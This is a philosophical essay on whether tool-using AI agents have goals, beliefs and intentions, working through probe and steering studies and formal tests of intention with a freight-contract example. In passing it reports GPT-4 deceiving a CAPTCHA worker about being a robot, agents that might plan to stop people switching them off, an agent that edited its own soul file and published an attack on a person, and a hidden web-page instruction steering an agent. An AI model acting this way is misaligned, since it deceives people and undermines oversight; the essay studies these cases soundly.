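When Dung wrote, chat models were easy to judge. ChatGPT acted only when someone prompted it, and a language model on its own could produce only text. Dung also noted that a chatbot with no memory between conversations has little ability to plan long-term.

Those remarks still fit a bare model, but developers now build models into programs that run in a loop. The program sends the model a task, and the model replies with text that includes a command, such as a web search. The program runs the command, returns the result to the model and prompts it for the next step. Saved notes let the work continue later, and a timer can start it without a message from a user. In their 2026 update, Chai and Railton say that most modern AI agents already have components for planning, memory and tool use. They count agents that work entirely within software, such as Claude Code,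 OpenClaw and Cursor Agent, among the most commercially mature. Robots are mostly still in research or early deployment.

On Dung's dimensions, a thermostat, a chat model without tools and a current tool-using agent compare roughly as follows.

| Dimension | Thermostat | Chat model without tools | Tool-using AI agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goal-directedness | Borderline: it restores a set temperature | Minimal: ascribing goals helps predict its replies | At least minimal: it tries other routes to a goal when one fails |
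| Autonomy | Minimal at most: it switches itself on but learns nothing | Lacks the minimal level: it waits for a prompt, though it learned a great deal in training | Minimal or more: it can start on a timer, work for hours and adjust to results |
| Efficacy | High in Dung's sense, but only over one room's temperature | None: a person has to act on its text | Low under supervision, higher if it can pay or sign without asking |
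| Planning | None | Limited: it can write a plan but cannot carry it out | Substantial: it forms sub-goals and revises them over many steps |
| Intentionality | None | Disputed | Disputed |

The thermostat is borderline because it keeps a state steady, as Dung's definition requires, but we can predict its behavior without ascribing desires to it. Wong uses it in *Interrogating artificial agency* to illustrate Dennett's "design stance", in which we understand a device by knowing what its makers designed it to do. If the thermostat does count as goal-directed, it scores higher than the chat model on efficacy but lower on planning, so neither has more agency than the other. The tool-using agent has more agency than the chat model, provided that adding tools does not lower its score for intentionality.

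Dung thinks an observer can usually rate autonomy and efficacy by watching what a system does, but that knowing the system's algorithm and training also helps in rating planning and high goal-directedness. Wong argues that both kinds of evidence are always necessary. People tend to see agency where there is none if they look only at behaviour, and to dismiss anything not built like the agents they already know if they look only at internal structure.

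### Goals that come from outside

At the symposium in May 2026, Hugo Cossette-Lefebvre objected that AI agents' goals come from outside them. *AI Narrative Breakdown. A Critical Assessment of Power and Promise* calls AI systems tools for the same reason, and also requires an agent to have an internal representation of the situation and a moment of conscious decision. Formosa, Hipólito and Montefiore (2025) similarly argue in *Artificial Intelligence (AI) and the Relationship between Agency, Autonomy, and Moral Patiency* that current systems work within pre-programmed objectives, so their goal-directedness is more apparent than real.

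But biology and upbringing also shape people, as Jeff Sebo noted at the same symposium. If having an outside cause meant that a goal was not one's own, nobody would have goals of their own. Dung argues that a theory of agency should be neutral about origins, so that evolution and engineering could both, in principle, produce agents. "Pre-programmed" is also a poor description of language models. Chai and Railton point out that developers train these models with general learning methods on large amounts of data and do not write rules for each response. AlphaZero, a game-playing program, discovered new chess strategies by playing against itself, although its goal of winning stayed fixed.

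The remaining difference is what an agent can do with a goal once it has one. Many philosophers hold that people govern themselves only if they can critically examine their values and give up the ones they reject. Some add that the values must not result from oppression. Formosa and colleagues compare current AI systems to people with a severely oppressive upbringing, because both have had their values imposed by others, and say that the systems cannot critically revise those values.

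The comparison is helpful, but it also weakens the objection. Someone brought up to believe she must always obey her husband may lack moral self-government, which philosophers call autonomy, but she still has agency, because she shops, cooks and writes letters on purpose.

An agent that can edit its own instructions, as MJ Rathbun could edit its soul file, can change a goal without having judged it. Such an agent might add a line simply because it had just read something similar on a web page. Better evidence of self-government would be that the agent had weighed the new goal against its other goals and kept to it when a user pushed for the old one. Without such evidence, the outside-goals objection is a good reason to call today's systems partial agents, but not to deny them agency altogether.

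### A living body, or something at stake

Formosa and colleagues also compare AI systems unfavourably with a bacterium, which constantly adjusts its movements and internal processes to stay alive. Wong explains such comparisons by noting that a living thing must keep maintaining itself or die. Finding food is its own goal because food helps it survive. The freight agent's work doesn't sustain the agent in this way. If the carrier loses every parcel, the company suffers but the agent runs exactly as before.

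Dung has a good argument against the claim that only living tissue can support agency. That claim implies that a machine that behaved and functioned exactly like a human being would not be an agent, which is hard to believe. Wong also sees no reason in principle why an artificial system could not have the kind of agency involved in reasoning without first being able to move a body.

The claim may instead be Barandiaran's, that an agent needs something at stake. Dung's answer does not affect this claim, because a machine could in principle also have to maintain itself, and Wong notes that the theory can extend to "life-like" systems. A better reply is that many goals have little to do with survival. People collect stamps, and some go on hunger strike. A defender of the theory could say that only a creature with a life to lose could have come to care about stamps or justice. That may be true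 of how caring began, but it does not show that every pursuit of a goal depends on having a life to lose.

An AI agent may also act to keep itself running. Chai and Railton warn that agents could form sub-plans to stop people from turning them off. Such an agent would protect itself to complete its task, whereas a bacterium finds food to stay alive. This difference is worth recording in a profile. It bears on whether anything can matter to the system, but not on whether the system or the buyer picked the carrier.

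### What is up to the system

A sceptic may also say that nothing is ever really up to an AI system. The phrase comes from the philosopher Helen Steward. Van Lier's 2023 paper *Understanding Large Language Models through the Lens of Artificial Agency* applies her ideas to language models, in response to a definition of agency so broad that it covers earthquakes, because they change their surroundings. For Steward, an agent settles things. An animal has to eat, but it settles when to eat, which route to take to its food and how fast to go, and it could have done otherwise.

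Van Lier uses Edmund Husserl's notion of "indeterminate determinability" to describe how agents behave. An agent follows stable patterns that depend on what kind of thing it is, its history and its surroundings, but it can always depart from them. For example, a friend who has only ever ordered fish may order lamb tonight.

Van Lier left open whether language models pass this test. Their probabilities produce stable patterns and the random draw makes each output partly unpredictable, which resembles what Husserl described. But van Lier asked whether training on texts amounts to a personal history, and whether a model can decline to respond or settle anything without a prompt. Systems that act more independently are also hard to classify. In a "self-driving laboratory", an AI system designs experiments and a robot carries them out, but the equipment limits what they can try and the method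 is often fixed. Van Lier thought one could reasonably call this either autonomy or a high level of automation.

Some of van Lier's questions are easier to answer now. The OpenClaw agents on Moltbook ran on a timer and could post or stay silent. In the freight case, the buyer set the saving and the deadline, but no person chose the carrier, the length of the contract or the wording of the memo.

The sceptic can reply that the system did not settle its outputs either. If they depended on a random draw, they were no more up to the system than the result of a toss is up to the coin. If they depended on the computation, the developer's design and the input fixed them in advance. But this argument applies equally to people, whose brain activity also either follows from earlier conditions or involves some chance. Steward responds that agency is incompatible with a fully deterministic world, and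 that animal behaviour gives us reason to think we do not live in one.

Van Lier leaves that dispute open and adopts a more modest standard, by which it makes sense to call a system an agent if things appear to be up to it. That is sufficient for attribution, as long as someone has checked what the instructions and permissions left for the system to decide. By this standard, the choice of carrier was up to the freight agent, but the decision to cut costs was not.

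### What a profile leaves out

A system's profile does not establish who produced a particular act. Wong distinguishes whether something can act at all from whether a particular behaviour was its action. A healthy adult is an agent, but when a doctor taps her knee and her leg jerks, the jerk is not her action. Similarly, an AI system may produce one output through what it has learned and another through a circuit fault.

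The freight agent would have had the same profile if the buyer had typed the carrier's name into the prompt, but the buyer would then have chosen the carrier, however capable the agent was of choosing one. If a supplier had instead hidden an instruction to the agent in a web page that the agent read while comparing quotes, much of the choice would trace back to the supplier.

MJ Rathbun's profile has the same limit. The agent was able to write and publish the attack on Shambaugh without help, but it had that ability whether or not its operator ordered the attack.

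## Deciding whether the system has beliefs, desires and intentions

The comparison of a thermostat, a chat model and a tool-using agent did not settle whether the two AI systems act for reasons. On the standard theory of action, that depends on whether they have beliefs and desires. List defines a belief as a representation of how things are and a desire as a representation of a state of things to bring about. An intention, in Bratman's sense, adds commitment to a plan. If the freight agent had such states, it chose the carrier on purpose, and the deal reflected its purposes as well as the buyer's. Otherwise, only people had purposes in the deal, and the agent's choice was just one of its causes.

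### Explaining behaviour from the intentional stance

To take Dennett's intentional stance is to predict a system's behaviour by ascribing beliefs and desires to it. Interpretationists, who include Dennett and Davidson, hold that if this works well, nothing more is needed for a mind of this kind:

1. A system has beliefs and desires if ascribing them is the best explanation of sufficiently complex behaviour.
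2. Ascribing them is the best explanation of what some AI agents do.
3. Therefore those agents have beliefs and desires.

Goldstein and Levinstein (2026), in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, explain that a system's desires are the goals its actions promote, and its beliefs are whatever would have to be true for the actions to promote those goals. Beliefs and desires therefore have to be ascribed together. Someone who opens an umbrella may want to stay dry and believe that umbrellas keep rain off, or want to get wet and believe that umbrellas let rain through. Only observing more of the person's behaviour can rule out the second pair.

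AI coding agents now split a task into sub-goals, write and test code across many files, and change course when a test fails. Goldstein and Levinstein think an interpretationist would naturally say that such an agent has beliefs about the code, a desire to satisfy the user and an intention to follow its current plan.

The freight agent's behaviour also fits this pattern. It gathered quotes, compared them and signed with a carrier, which makes sense if it wanted the saving and believed this carrier would provide it. Assuming that it also wanted an unlicensed carrier would explain nothing more. An interpretationist would therefore say that the agent chose the carrier on purpose, to pursue a goal the buyer gave it, and that neither the agent nor the buyer meant to hire an unlicensed firm.

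### Internal states that represent the world

Representationalists, such as Jerry Fodor and Fred Dretske, want to know what produces the behaviour:

1. To believe something, a system needs an internal state that represents it and plays the right part in producing behaviour.
2. Two systems can behave alike although only one has such states.
3. Therefore behaviour alone cannot establish that a system has beliefs.

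Goldstein and Levinstein divide the problem into two questions, whether language models have internal representations and whether they have stable dispositions to act. They answer yes to the first, arguing that language models meet five conditions taken from competing theories of representation. Much of their evidence comes from Othello-GPT, a language model that researchers trained on lists of moves in the board game Othello without describing the rules or the board.

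- Information: a state must carry information about the world, as smoke carries information about fire. Researchers test for this with a probe, a separate program that learns to read facts from a model's activations, the temporary numerical states of the network as it processes text. A probe on Othello-GPT could tell whether each square was black, white or blank with an error rate of 1.7%.
- Causal power: the state must affect what the system does. The probe might have worked out the board for itself from a record of the moves, so the researchers edited the activations to change a square. The model's predicted moves changed accordingly.
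- Ordinary reasoning: the states must combine in ways that make sense of the world. The researchers left out of the training data every game that began with one of the four possible opening moves, and the model played those games just as well.
- Structure: relations among the states must mirror relations among the things they represent, as on a map. After seeing examples that matched names for reds to numerical colour values, GPT-3 could match names for blues, although it had learned only from text.
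- Selection: the state must have a function that comes from a selection process. Toads evolved a visual state that responds to small, dark, moving objects because it helped them catch flies. Training similarly keeps the settings that reduce a model's errors.

Goldstein and Levinstein also report contrary evidence. Othello-GPT may choose moves partly by applying thousands of narrow rules, and a model that performs well on navigation tasks can have an incoherent internal map. They add that a robot vacuum cleaner may meet some of the conditions to a degree, although language models meet them better.

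A more important limit for attribution is that an internal representation of the Othello board resembles a belief rather than a desire. It describes how things are, and a system could have thousands of such representations without wanting anything.

### Goals and plans inside models

Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, looked for goals more directly. They had GPT-OSS-20B, an OpenAI model, move one square at a time through a grid with walls until it reached a goal square. They used probes to recover a rough map of the grid from the model's activations from before it started to reason. The probes identified about 70% of the squares correctly, and their top prediction for the goal's position was off by less than two squares on average, even on the largest grids.

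The decoded map helps to distinguish an agent with bad information from one without a goal. An agent that moves away from the real goal may be heading for where it takes the goal to be. On average, 57.9% of the moves that were wrong on the real grid were right on the decoded map. Some of these must have matched by chance, since there are only four possible moves. Overall, the agent's moves also fitted the real grid slightly better than the decoded map, so the map is at best an approximation of whatever the model was using.

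Another probe predicted the model's next ten moves all at once from its activations. Just after the model had finished reasoning, the probe got the first move right 66% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. It was less accurate over longer sequences. At best, it got the first five moves all right 7.3% of the time, using activations recorded before the reasoning, which was still above the 0.1% expected from guessing.

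None of this shows that the decoded goal or plan caused the agent's behaviour. *Representation Without Control* (2026) explains that a probe may read something in a model's activations that has no influence on the model's output. Steering is a stronger test, in which researchers add a pattern to the activations and see whether behaviour changes as expected.

On this test, the evidence is mixed. When Arghal and colleagues replaced activations with those from a grid where the goal or the agent had moved, the model's action changed only when they replaced every layer's activations together. That comes close to showing the model a different grid, so it reveals little about a stored goal. *The belief-action gap in language model agents* (2026) reports that a probe could predict fairly well, from a state late in a model's reasoning, how settled its next action was. Pushing that state towards a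 chosen action produced the action in 3.6% of cases, the same rate as a random push. The experimenters caution that the state may still influence the action, because they tried only some layers and directions.

*Neural Procedural Memory* (2026) had more success. In one example, steering that strengthened features linked to early planning cut an agent's run from 33 steps to 14. That is good evidence that internal states influence how an agent works, but working more efficiently is different from intending a particular result. Researchers have shown that models carry information about goals, but have not reliably shown that this information controls what the models do. A representationalist should therefore suspend judgement about the freight agent and give its memo little weight until someone links the reasons in it to the states that produced the choice.

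### Why dispositions to act remain open

Goldstein and Levinstein are much less confident about action than about representation. They reject the objection that a language model cannot act because it only produces text. They argue that a person whose whole life took place in text could still want things, and that some models control robot arms. They also cite experiments with economic games such as the Ultimatum Game, in which one player proposes how to split a sum and the other accepts or refuses. An earlier version of ChatGPT tended to offer more as proposer if it had already played the responder.

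Three features of current agents are reasons to hesitate before ascribing beliefs, desires and intentions to them. Users specify the goals, so the desires that an interpretationist ascribes may only repeat the prompt. Each session starts with no memory of earlier ones, so beliefs don't accumulate as a person's do. Training, the deployer's instructions and the user's prompt may also conflict, with no clear ranking among them.

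The first repeats the outside-goals objection and supports calling these systems partial agents. The second applies less to the many agents that now save notes and reread them. The third is the most serious because it raises the possibility that an agent's behaviour has no single set of aims behind it.

### Derived intentionality and the sampling argument

Keshet denies that language models have any beliefs, desires or intentions. He uses "intentionality" in the philosophical sense of a state's being about something, and distinguishes two kinds. A person who sees a dog and thinks "There is a dog in the yard" has a thought with intrinsic intentionality, because it means something to her. A thermometer that reads 22°C has only derived intentionality, because the reading is about the temperature only for the people who use it. The person is mistaken if there is no dog, but the thermometer is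 merely faulty if the temperature is really 15°C.

His argument concerns moral responsibility, but its middle steps would also rule out intentions:

1. Moral responsibility requires an agent that can commit itself to something.
2. Such commitment requires intrinsic intentionality and the ability to regard one's actions as one's own.
3. Language models have neither.
4. Therefore they are not appropriate subjects of moral responsibility.

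The sampling argument supports the third step. Because the system draws each word at random from the model's probabilities, the same prompt can lead to different answers. Keshet argues that this variation is only chance, though it may look like choosing, because nothing weighed the alternatives or endorsed the result. He says the same of reasoning models, which may produce several candidate answers and keep the most frequent without recognising that any has better reasons behind it.

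Keshet is right that a random draw is not a choice, but the system may still have made one. Engineers can remove the draw, without changing anything else, by setting a model always to take the most probable word. And if the freight agent would have named the same carrier on almost every run, the carrier was already settled when the system computed the probabilities, and the draw affected only the wording of the memo.

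The argument therefore rests on the claim about derived intentionality. Keshet says that models learn only how symbols relate to other symbols, so nothing connects the symbols to the world. Goldstein and Levinstein reply that text about cats exists because of cats, so a causal chain runs from cats to the model. The connection can also be indirect. A barometer reading represents a coming storm, though neither causes the other, because falling air pressure causes both. Many models now also process images. Keshet answers that these models still rely mainly on text and often describe things that aren't in the picture, but a person who misreads a scene still has thoughts about it.

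Functionalists object that a mental state is any state that plays the right causal role, whether in a brain or a computer. Keshet replies that matching human inputs and outputs would not make a system's states meaningful to the system itself. But functionalists also care about the causal roles of states inside the system, which investigators can study with probes and steering. If even the right internal organisation would not be enough, it is unclear what evidence could show that a state means something to a machine. Keshet may still be correct, but his view is difficult for an investigator to apply to a particular case.

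*Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) finds no strong evidence that AI systems have the agency people ascribe to them. It discusses a proposal that a model's words can be about things because the model uses a mapping between its internal states and the world. The paper points out that even if this is right, it doesn't follow that the model uses the mapping intentionally. Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025), in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, argue that words have literal meaning only if certain intentions lie behind them, and that language models cannot plausibly have those intentions. On their view, the freight memo would state no reasons, although the buyer read it as if it did.

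If the system has no intentions, every purpose behind the result must be a human's, and some features of the result may have no purpose behind them. *Creativity Reconsidered* (2026) considers whether an image generator's intentions could derive from the people who prompt it. Their prompts are usually minimal, and in some products a second model rewrites the prompt before it reaches the generator. Similarly, the buyer asked for 10% by Friday, and nobody intended anything about a one-year term. Keshet could accept this and say that the term had causes but that no one intended it, like the pattern of cracks in a dropped plate.

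### How far the question is empirical

List takes the intentional stance from Dennett but not the idea that agency consists in being predictable from it, which seems to leave agency in the eye of the beholder. A driving licence is evidence that someone can drive, but the ability does not consist in having the licence. In the same way, List treats a successful explanation in terms of beliefs and desires as evidence that a system really has them, just as the success of physics is evidence that gravity is real. The argument runs:

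1. If we cannot explain a system well without ascribing beliefs and desires to it, that is good evidence that it has them.
2. Only investigation can show whether we can explain a given system well without them.
3. Therefore whether the system has them is largely an empirical matter.

List quotes the phrase "largely an empirical matter" from Levinstein and another philosopher, Daniel Herrmann. They argue that an accurate internal picture of the world could help a model predict the next word, so training might produce beliefs even though nobody trained the model to have them.

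List's condition excludes thermostats and simple chess computers, because a mechanical description explains them just as well. It is stricter than Dung's test for minimal goal-directedness, which a chess program passes.

List also requires the right state to make the difference to the action. A committee member raises her arm because she intends to vote yes. Without the intention she would not have raised it, and with the intention she would still have raised it in slightly different circumstances. The exact pattern of neural activity matters less, since many patterns would have produced the same vote. The freight agent's goal of saving money would make the difference if the agent still picked a cheap carrier when the random draws came out differently, and picked another carrier when the buyer asked for speed.

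Keshet would say that even a perfect explanation of this kind shows only how people model the system. An experiment can show that the agent's behaviour depends on a goal state, but not whether that dependence is enough to count as wanting something, so experiments cannot settle the disagreement. List's approach is still the most useful for attribution, because it specifies what an investigator should look for and allows the answer to differ between systems.

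### When aims change with the prompt

A language model can behave very differently when someone slightly rewords a request. Murray Shanahan and colleagues made this point in 2023, and Goldstein and Levinstein consider instability potentially the most serious threat to the idea that language models have beliefs and desires. If a model's apparent aims disappear when the prompt is rephrased, it is hard to see its behaviour as pursuing a goal.

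A change in an AI system's aims counts against its having desires only when the change results from something irrelevant, such as how a request is worded. A clerk who books trains on Monday and hotels on Tuesday because her manager asked her to is not unstable. But if she recommended one carrier when asked about "freight" and another when asked about "shipping", we would doubt that she had any real preference between them.

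The grid experiments provide some evidence on both sides. Arghal and colleagues found that rotating or mirroring the grids, or swapping the start with the goal, had no significant effect on the agent's performance. But when they added a key that had no use in the task, the agent picked it up in 17% of runs. In another grid, with two equally short routes to the goal and a useless key on one of them, the agent collected the key in 67% of runs and reached the goal slightly less often than in a matching grid without the key. They conjecture that the model had learned in training to associate keys with progress in games, and that this association competed with the goal in the prompt.

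Goldstein and Levinstein suggest two ways to defend desires against the charge of instability. One is to treat each session as a separate agent, so that the agent playing chess today wants to win and has no interest in the poetry the same model wrote yesterday. This fits how people use these systems, but if every change in behaviour created a new agent, no behaviour could count against the claim that the system has desires. The defence therefore works only if aims hold steady within a session. The other suggestion is that one stable goal, such as pleasing the user, lies behind all the variation, and that the model sometimes says things it does not believe. This too could explain away any behaviour, unless someone can name behaviour that the supposed goal rules out.

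A third response is that the model plays characters. On this view, saying that a chatbot wants to help is useful but not literally true, like saying that Sherlock Holmes suspects the butler. *Three frameworks for AI mentality* (2026) objects that role-play normally requires someone to play the role. An actor playing Macbeth doesn't want to kill the king, but does want to perform well. If the model has no desires of its own, nobody is playing the role, and the comparison explains less than it seems to. The paper also questions whether users can keep the fiction in mind when companies design chatbots to seem human. It argues instead for ascribing belief-like and desire-like states to language models to a limited degree.

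The role-play view would change little about the freight contract, since a system that only plays a cost-cutting assistant still signs a real contract. It matters more for predicting what the system will do next. A person who really objects to using unlicensed carriers will probably still object in her next job, but a system playing a role may stop objecting when its prompt changes.

Friedman and Duede (2026), in *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior*, also raise the possibility that language models accept things without believing them. To accept something, in Bratman's sense, is to treat it as true for practical purposes, as a lawyer may treat a client as innocent in court. Acceptance changes with what is at stake, while belief responds to evidence and normally stays the same across contexts. A probe that detects what a model treats as true cannot easily distinguish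 the two, so researchers would have to vary the stakes and the evidence separately. If the freight agent had the same information both times, but assumed a carrier was licensed when the order was small and checked when it was large, it had accepted that the carrier was licensed without believing it.

### The weights, the running instance or the persona

If the system has beliefs and desires, they could belong to at least three things. The weights are the fixed numerical settings that training produces. A running instance is one session in which those weights process a particular prompt. The persona is the character that appears in the text, such as a cheerful assistant or the self-proclaimed programming god in MJ Rathbun's soul file.

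Most particular aims probably don't belong to the weights. The same weights can play White in one session and Black in another, even in the same game, so they cannot want White to win. They may still have lasting tendencies, such as the pull towards keys. Goldstein and Levinstein draw a related distinction between representations stored in the weights and those active while the model responds to a prompt.

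A running instance is a better candidate for holding the intention behind a particular act, because it has the prompt, the results of earlier steps and any plan. But an instance may last only minutes, and an agent's work can continue across many instances using saved notes. List compares an AI system that acts only when prompted to a hibernating animal, whose agency is temporarily dormant. The comparison works best when something carries the aims from one active period to the next. For the freight agent, that would be the saved plan and the standing instructions.

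List argues that free will, if an AI system has it, belongs to the whole system and not to the computer that runs it, just as a person's free will belongs to her and not to her brain. The same reasoning supports ascribing intentions to the running instance together with its files and tools.

The MJ Rathbun case shows why a persona is not the same thing as the model running it. Its operator reported switching between models from several companies, so the weights changed while the name, the soul file and the blog remained. Someone who says that MJ Rathbun wanted revenge on Shambaugh might mean that the character in the blog post wanted it, which anyone can check by reading the post. They might instead mean that whatever system was running at the time pursued revenge, which the post alone cannot establish.

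Asking where an aim came from is often more useful for attribution than asking which candidate had it. An aim that appears under many different prompts probably comes from training, which points to the developer. One that appears only with a certain soul file or standing instruction points to whoever wrote that text. In MJ Rathbun's case, the agent may have written part of the soul file itself. An aim that neither training nor instructions explain, and that arose from what happened during the run, is the most likely to be the system's own contribution.

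### Checking a written plan against Bratman's roles

Bratman's account explains what intentions do beyond what beliefs and desires do. *A Primer on Computational Semantics for Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) lists several functional roles of intentions based on his work. Suppose the freight agent had written this plan before it started: get quotes, check licences, pick the cheapest qualified carrier, sign, write the memo. To work as an intention, the plan would have to do the following.

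| Role of an intention | What to look for in the freight case | How current agents compare |
|---|---|---|
| It sets a problem that the agent must solve | The agent turns "save 10%" into steps it can carry out | Well: agents routinely split tasks into sub-goals |
| It screens out conflicting intentions | Having settled on one carrier for a year, the agent does not promise the same loads to another | Plausible while the plan is in view; doubtful in a later session unless the agent saves and rereads it |
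| The agent tracks whether it is succeeding | When a carrier fails to reply, the agent asks again or tries another | Fairly well: agents retry after failed tests, but can get stuck repeating an action |
| The agent believes that success is possible | If every quote is too high, the agent stops and reports it | Depends on the run; the log would show whether it carried on regardless |
| The agent need not intend the side effects | The agent expects the old carrier to lose business but does nothing to make sure of it | Hard to tell from the plan, which may not mention side effects |

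The last row matters most for the licence. If the plan included a licence check and the agent skipped it, the plan was not guiding the work at that point. If the agent made the check, found no licence and signed anyway, it knew it was hiring an unlicensed carrier, but this could have been a side effect of getting the lowest price. It was intended if the agent would have changed course had the cheap carrier been licensed. Formal behavioural tests address this kind of question.

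A written plan can fill these roles fairly straightforwardly, because the model rereads it before each step. But the model may ignore a plan it has written, so some philosophers look for intentions among its internal states. Iwan Williams (abstract on PhilPeople) compared two kinds of internal representation with five features of human intentions, with mixed results. According to Friedman and Duede, Williams thinks these representations can steer the output, have abstract content and concern words at least ten places ahead. They match human intentions less well on commitment and planning.

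The evidence on commitment comes from rhyming couplets. Before a model writes the second line, researchers can detect the word it is heading for, such as "hat". But an alternative such as "cat" also influences how the model writes the line, and Williams thinks this is unlike a commitment. Friedman and Duede reply that people also keep a Plan B in mind, and often carry out Plan A in a way that leaves Plan B open. This reply weakens the objection but does not remove it. A traveller who intends to catch the train may stay near the bus stop in case the train is cancelled. To show that "cat" is a backup in this sense, researchers would need to find that the model switches to it when "hat" no longer fits, not just that both words affect the line.

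*A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) discusses an early safety test in which GPT-4 had to get past a CAPTCHA, a puzzle meant to keep out bots. The model asked a freelance worker to solve it, and the worker jokingly asked whether it was a robot. When prompted to write out its reasoning, the model wrote "I should not reveal that I am a robot", and then deceived the worker. Because this reasoning matched what the model did next, it is better evidence of an intention than a memo written afterwards to justify a choice. Whether or not the model really intended to deceive, people had given it only the goal of solving the puzzle, and the deception emerged as a means to that goal.

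## Testing from behaviour what a system intended

Probing a model's internal states takes access that usually only its developer has. A behavioural test needs less access. The tester runs the system again, changes what its action would lead to, and checks whether it still acts the same way. MacDermott, Fox and colleagues explain the idea with a man who turns on his sprinkler to make the grass green. If that is his reason, he will probably stop once he has grass that needs no watering, whereas a man who watered only out of habit would carry on.

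*The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward, MacDermott and colleagues, 2024) says that an agent intended an outcome of its action if another action would have been just as good for the agent, had that outcome been guaranteed under it. In one example, Bob burns down his garage for the insurance money, and the fire also destroys Alice's car. If Bob were sure of the money without a fire, he would have no reason to start one, so he intended to get the money. He would still want the fire if Alice's car were going to burn anyway, so he did not intend to destroy the car, although he knew it would happen. Some legal definitions of intent also cover side effects that the agent was almost certain would follow.

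### The freight contract in numbers

Suppose the freight agent had two offers. The unlicensed carrier would save 10% and a licensed one 6%, and the agent cared only about the size of the saving. It picked the unlicensed carrier. It intended a given outcome if the following holds:

value of the chosen action ≤ value of the alternative, with the outcome guaranteed

| What the tester guarantees under the alternative | Unlicensed carrier (chosen) | Licensed carrier (alternative) | Result |
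|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 10% | 6% | The agent picks the unlicensed carrier |
| A 10% saving | 10% | 10% | The agent intended the saving |
| No licence | 10% | 6% | The lack of a licence was a side effect |
| No licence, if going without one is what makes a carrier cheap | 10% | 10% | The agent intended the lack of a licence, as a means |

In the third row, the second carrier loses its licence but still saves only 6%, so the agent has no reason to switch. The last row assumes instead that unlicensed carriers are cheap because they skip inspections and insurance, and that the second carrier would match the 10% if it did the same. In that case the lack of a licence produces the saving, and an agent that knew this intended the lack of a licence. An investigator therefore has to find out why the carrier was cheap as well as what the agent did.

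A real agent might stick with its first choice when two offers are equally good, so a tester would do better to make the licensed carrier's saving slightly larger, say 10.1%, and repeat the run many times. If the agent then regularly picks the licensed carrier, it had no significant interest in avoiding a licence. If it keeps picking the unlicensed one, it has some reason other than the saving.

### Several reasons, and luck

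The simple definition fails when an agent has several reasons and none is enough alone. Ward and colleagues imagine Alice donating to charity because she wants to help people, look good to her friends and get a tax deduction. If each benefit is worth 3 to her and the donation costs her 5, donating is worth 4 overall. Keeping her money and still getting the deduction would be worth only 3, so she would still donate. On the simple definition, she therefore did not intend to get the deduction. The same applies to the other two benefits, so the definition implies that she donated for no reason.

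The second version of the definition lets the tester guarantee several outcomes together. An agent intended an outcome if that outcome belongs to a set that, if guaranteed, would make the alternative just as good, and no smaller part of the set would be enough. Any two of Alice's benefits are worth 6 together, which is more than 4, so she intended all three. The charity also signs her up for its newsletter, which is worth nothing to her. She did not intend that, because any set that works with the newsletter also works without it.

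A third version deals with chance. A spy sends false signals to lead enemy submarines into a minefield. When a signal fails to arrive, the submarine picks a direction at random and sometimes sails into the mines anyway. The spy wanted this outcome but did not intentionally cause it, since it would have happened whatever the spy did. Ward and colleagues therefore ask what the agent intended in each set of circumstances separately. If a price war had cut every carrier's rates by 10% on the day the freight agent signed, the agent would have wanted the saving but not intentionally caused it.

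### Drawing the decision as a graph

Ward and colleagues make the definition exact by using structural causal influence models. Each model has a diagram in which arrows run from causes to effects. The diagram contains a decision, the events that may follow from it, and a utility, which is a number for how good the result is for the agent. An arrow into the decision stands for something the agent knows when it decides. The model also includes rules for how each event depends on its causes, and probabilities for background conditions such as the weather.

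For the ordinary version of the freight case, the diagram has two branches:

choice of carrier → saving → utility

choice of carrier → no licence

An agent can intend an outcome only if the arrows lead from its decision to the outcome and from the outcome on to its utility. In this diagram nothing follows from the missing licence, so the agent cannot have intended it. If going without a licence is what makes a carrier cheap, there is one line instead:

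choice of carrier → no licence → saving → utility

Now the agent may have intended the outcome. Ward and colleagues proved that every intended outcome lies on a path of this kind, and that for any such path there are some rules and probabilities under which the agent does intend the outcome. To tell whether it did, an investigator therefore needs to know the actual rules and probabilities as well as the path.

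Intermediate steps towards a goal lie on these paths too. A robot that fetches coffee has to get beans, work the espresso machine and stop anyone from switching it off before it has finished. On this definition it intends all of these steps, although the person who asked for coffee may have intended none of them. In joint work, a machine may therefore have intended a step that the human who set the goal never thought of.

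The diagram has to represent the world as the agent sees it. In an example from the philosopher Roderick Chisholm, Louis is driving to his uncle's house to kill him. The plan makes him so nervous that he loses control of the car and kills a pedestrian, who turns out to be his uncle. Louis did not know the pedestrian was his uncle, so he did not intend to kill his uncle in this way. Likewise, if the freight agent never registered that the carrier was unlicensed, it did not intend to hire an unlicensed carrier, even if the missing licence explains the low price.

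### Choosing the alternatives and the variables

Ward and colleagues built on a definition from Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's *Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility* (2018). Under that definition, roughly, an agent intends to affect something if it would not have acted had the action made no difference to that thing. The particular result it intends is the best one it considers possible.

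Ward and colleagues object to this last part. They imagine a video app whose algorithm recommends addictive clips to keep a user watching. Sometimes the user falls asleep with the app running, which is the best result for the algorithm, although nothing it recommends can bring this about. On the earlier definition, the algorithm intends only the viewing time it gets while the user is asleep, whereas on theirs it intends only the viewing time its recommendations cause. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner had noticed a related difficulty themselves. Someone who buys a lottery ticket hopes to win the jackpot, but it would be strange to say that he intends to.

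Both definitions compare the action with a set of alternatives that someone has to choose. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner describe a man who takes a job that pays $1,000 and impresses his girlfriend. He took it for both reasons if the alternative was not working, but only to impress her if the alternative was another job at the same pay that would have pleased his parents. They suggest that the alternatives should sometimes include what society regards as the moral choice. In the freight case, this might be checking the carrier's licence before signing. If the check would have taken until Monday, this comparison shows that the agent skipped it to meet the buyer's Friday deadline, which a comparison with the other carrier's price would not show.

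Whether an outcome counts as intended also depends on which variables the causal model includes. In one version of the trolley problem, a runaway trolley is about to kill five people, and someone can divert it onto a loop of track where it will hit one man and stop. The person who diverts it intends the man's death if the model treats the hit and the death as one event, but intends only the hit if the model treats them as separate. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner accept that intention depends on the model and that people may disagree about which model is right. In a dispute over the freight contract, each side could choose the model that suited it, so it would be sensible to agree on one before running any tests.

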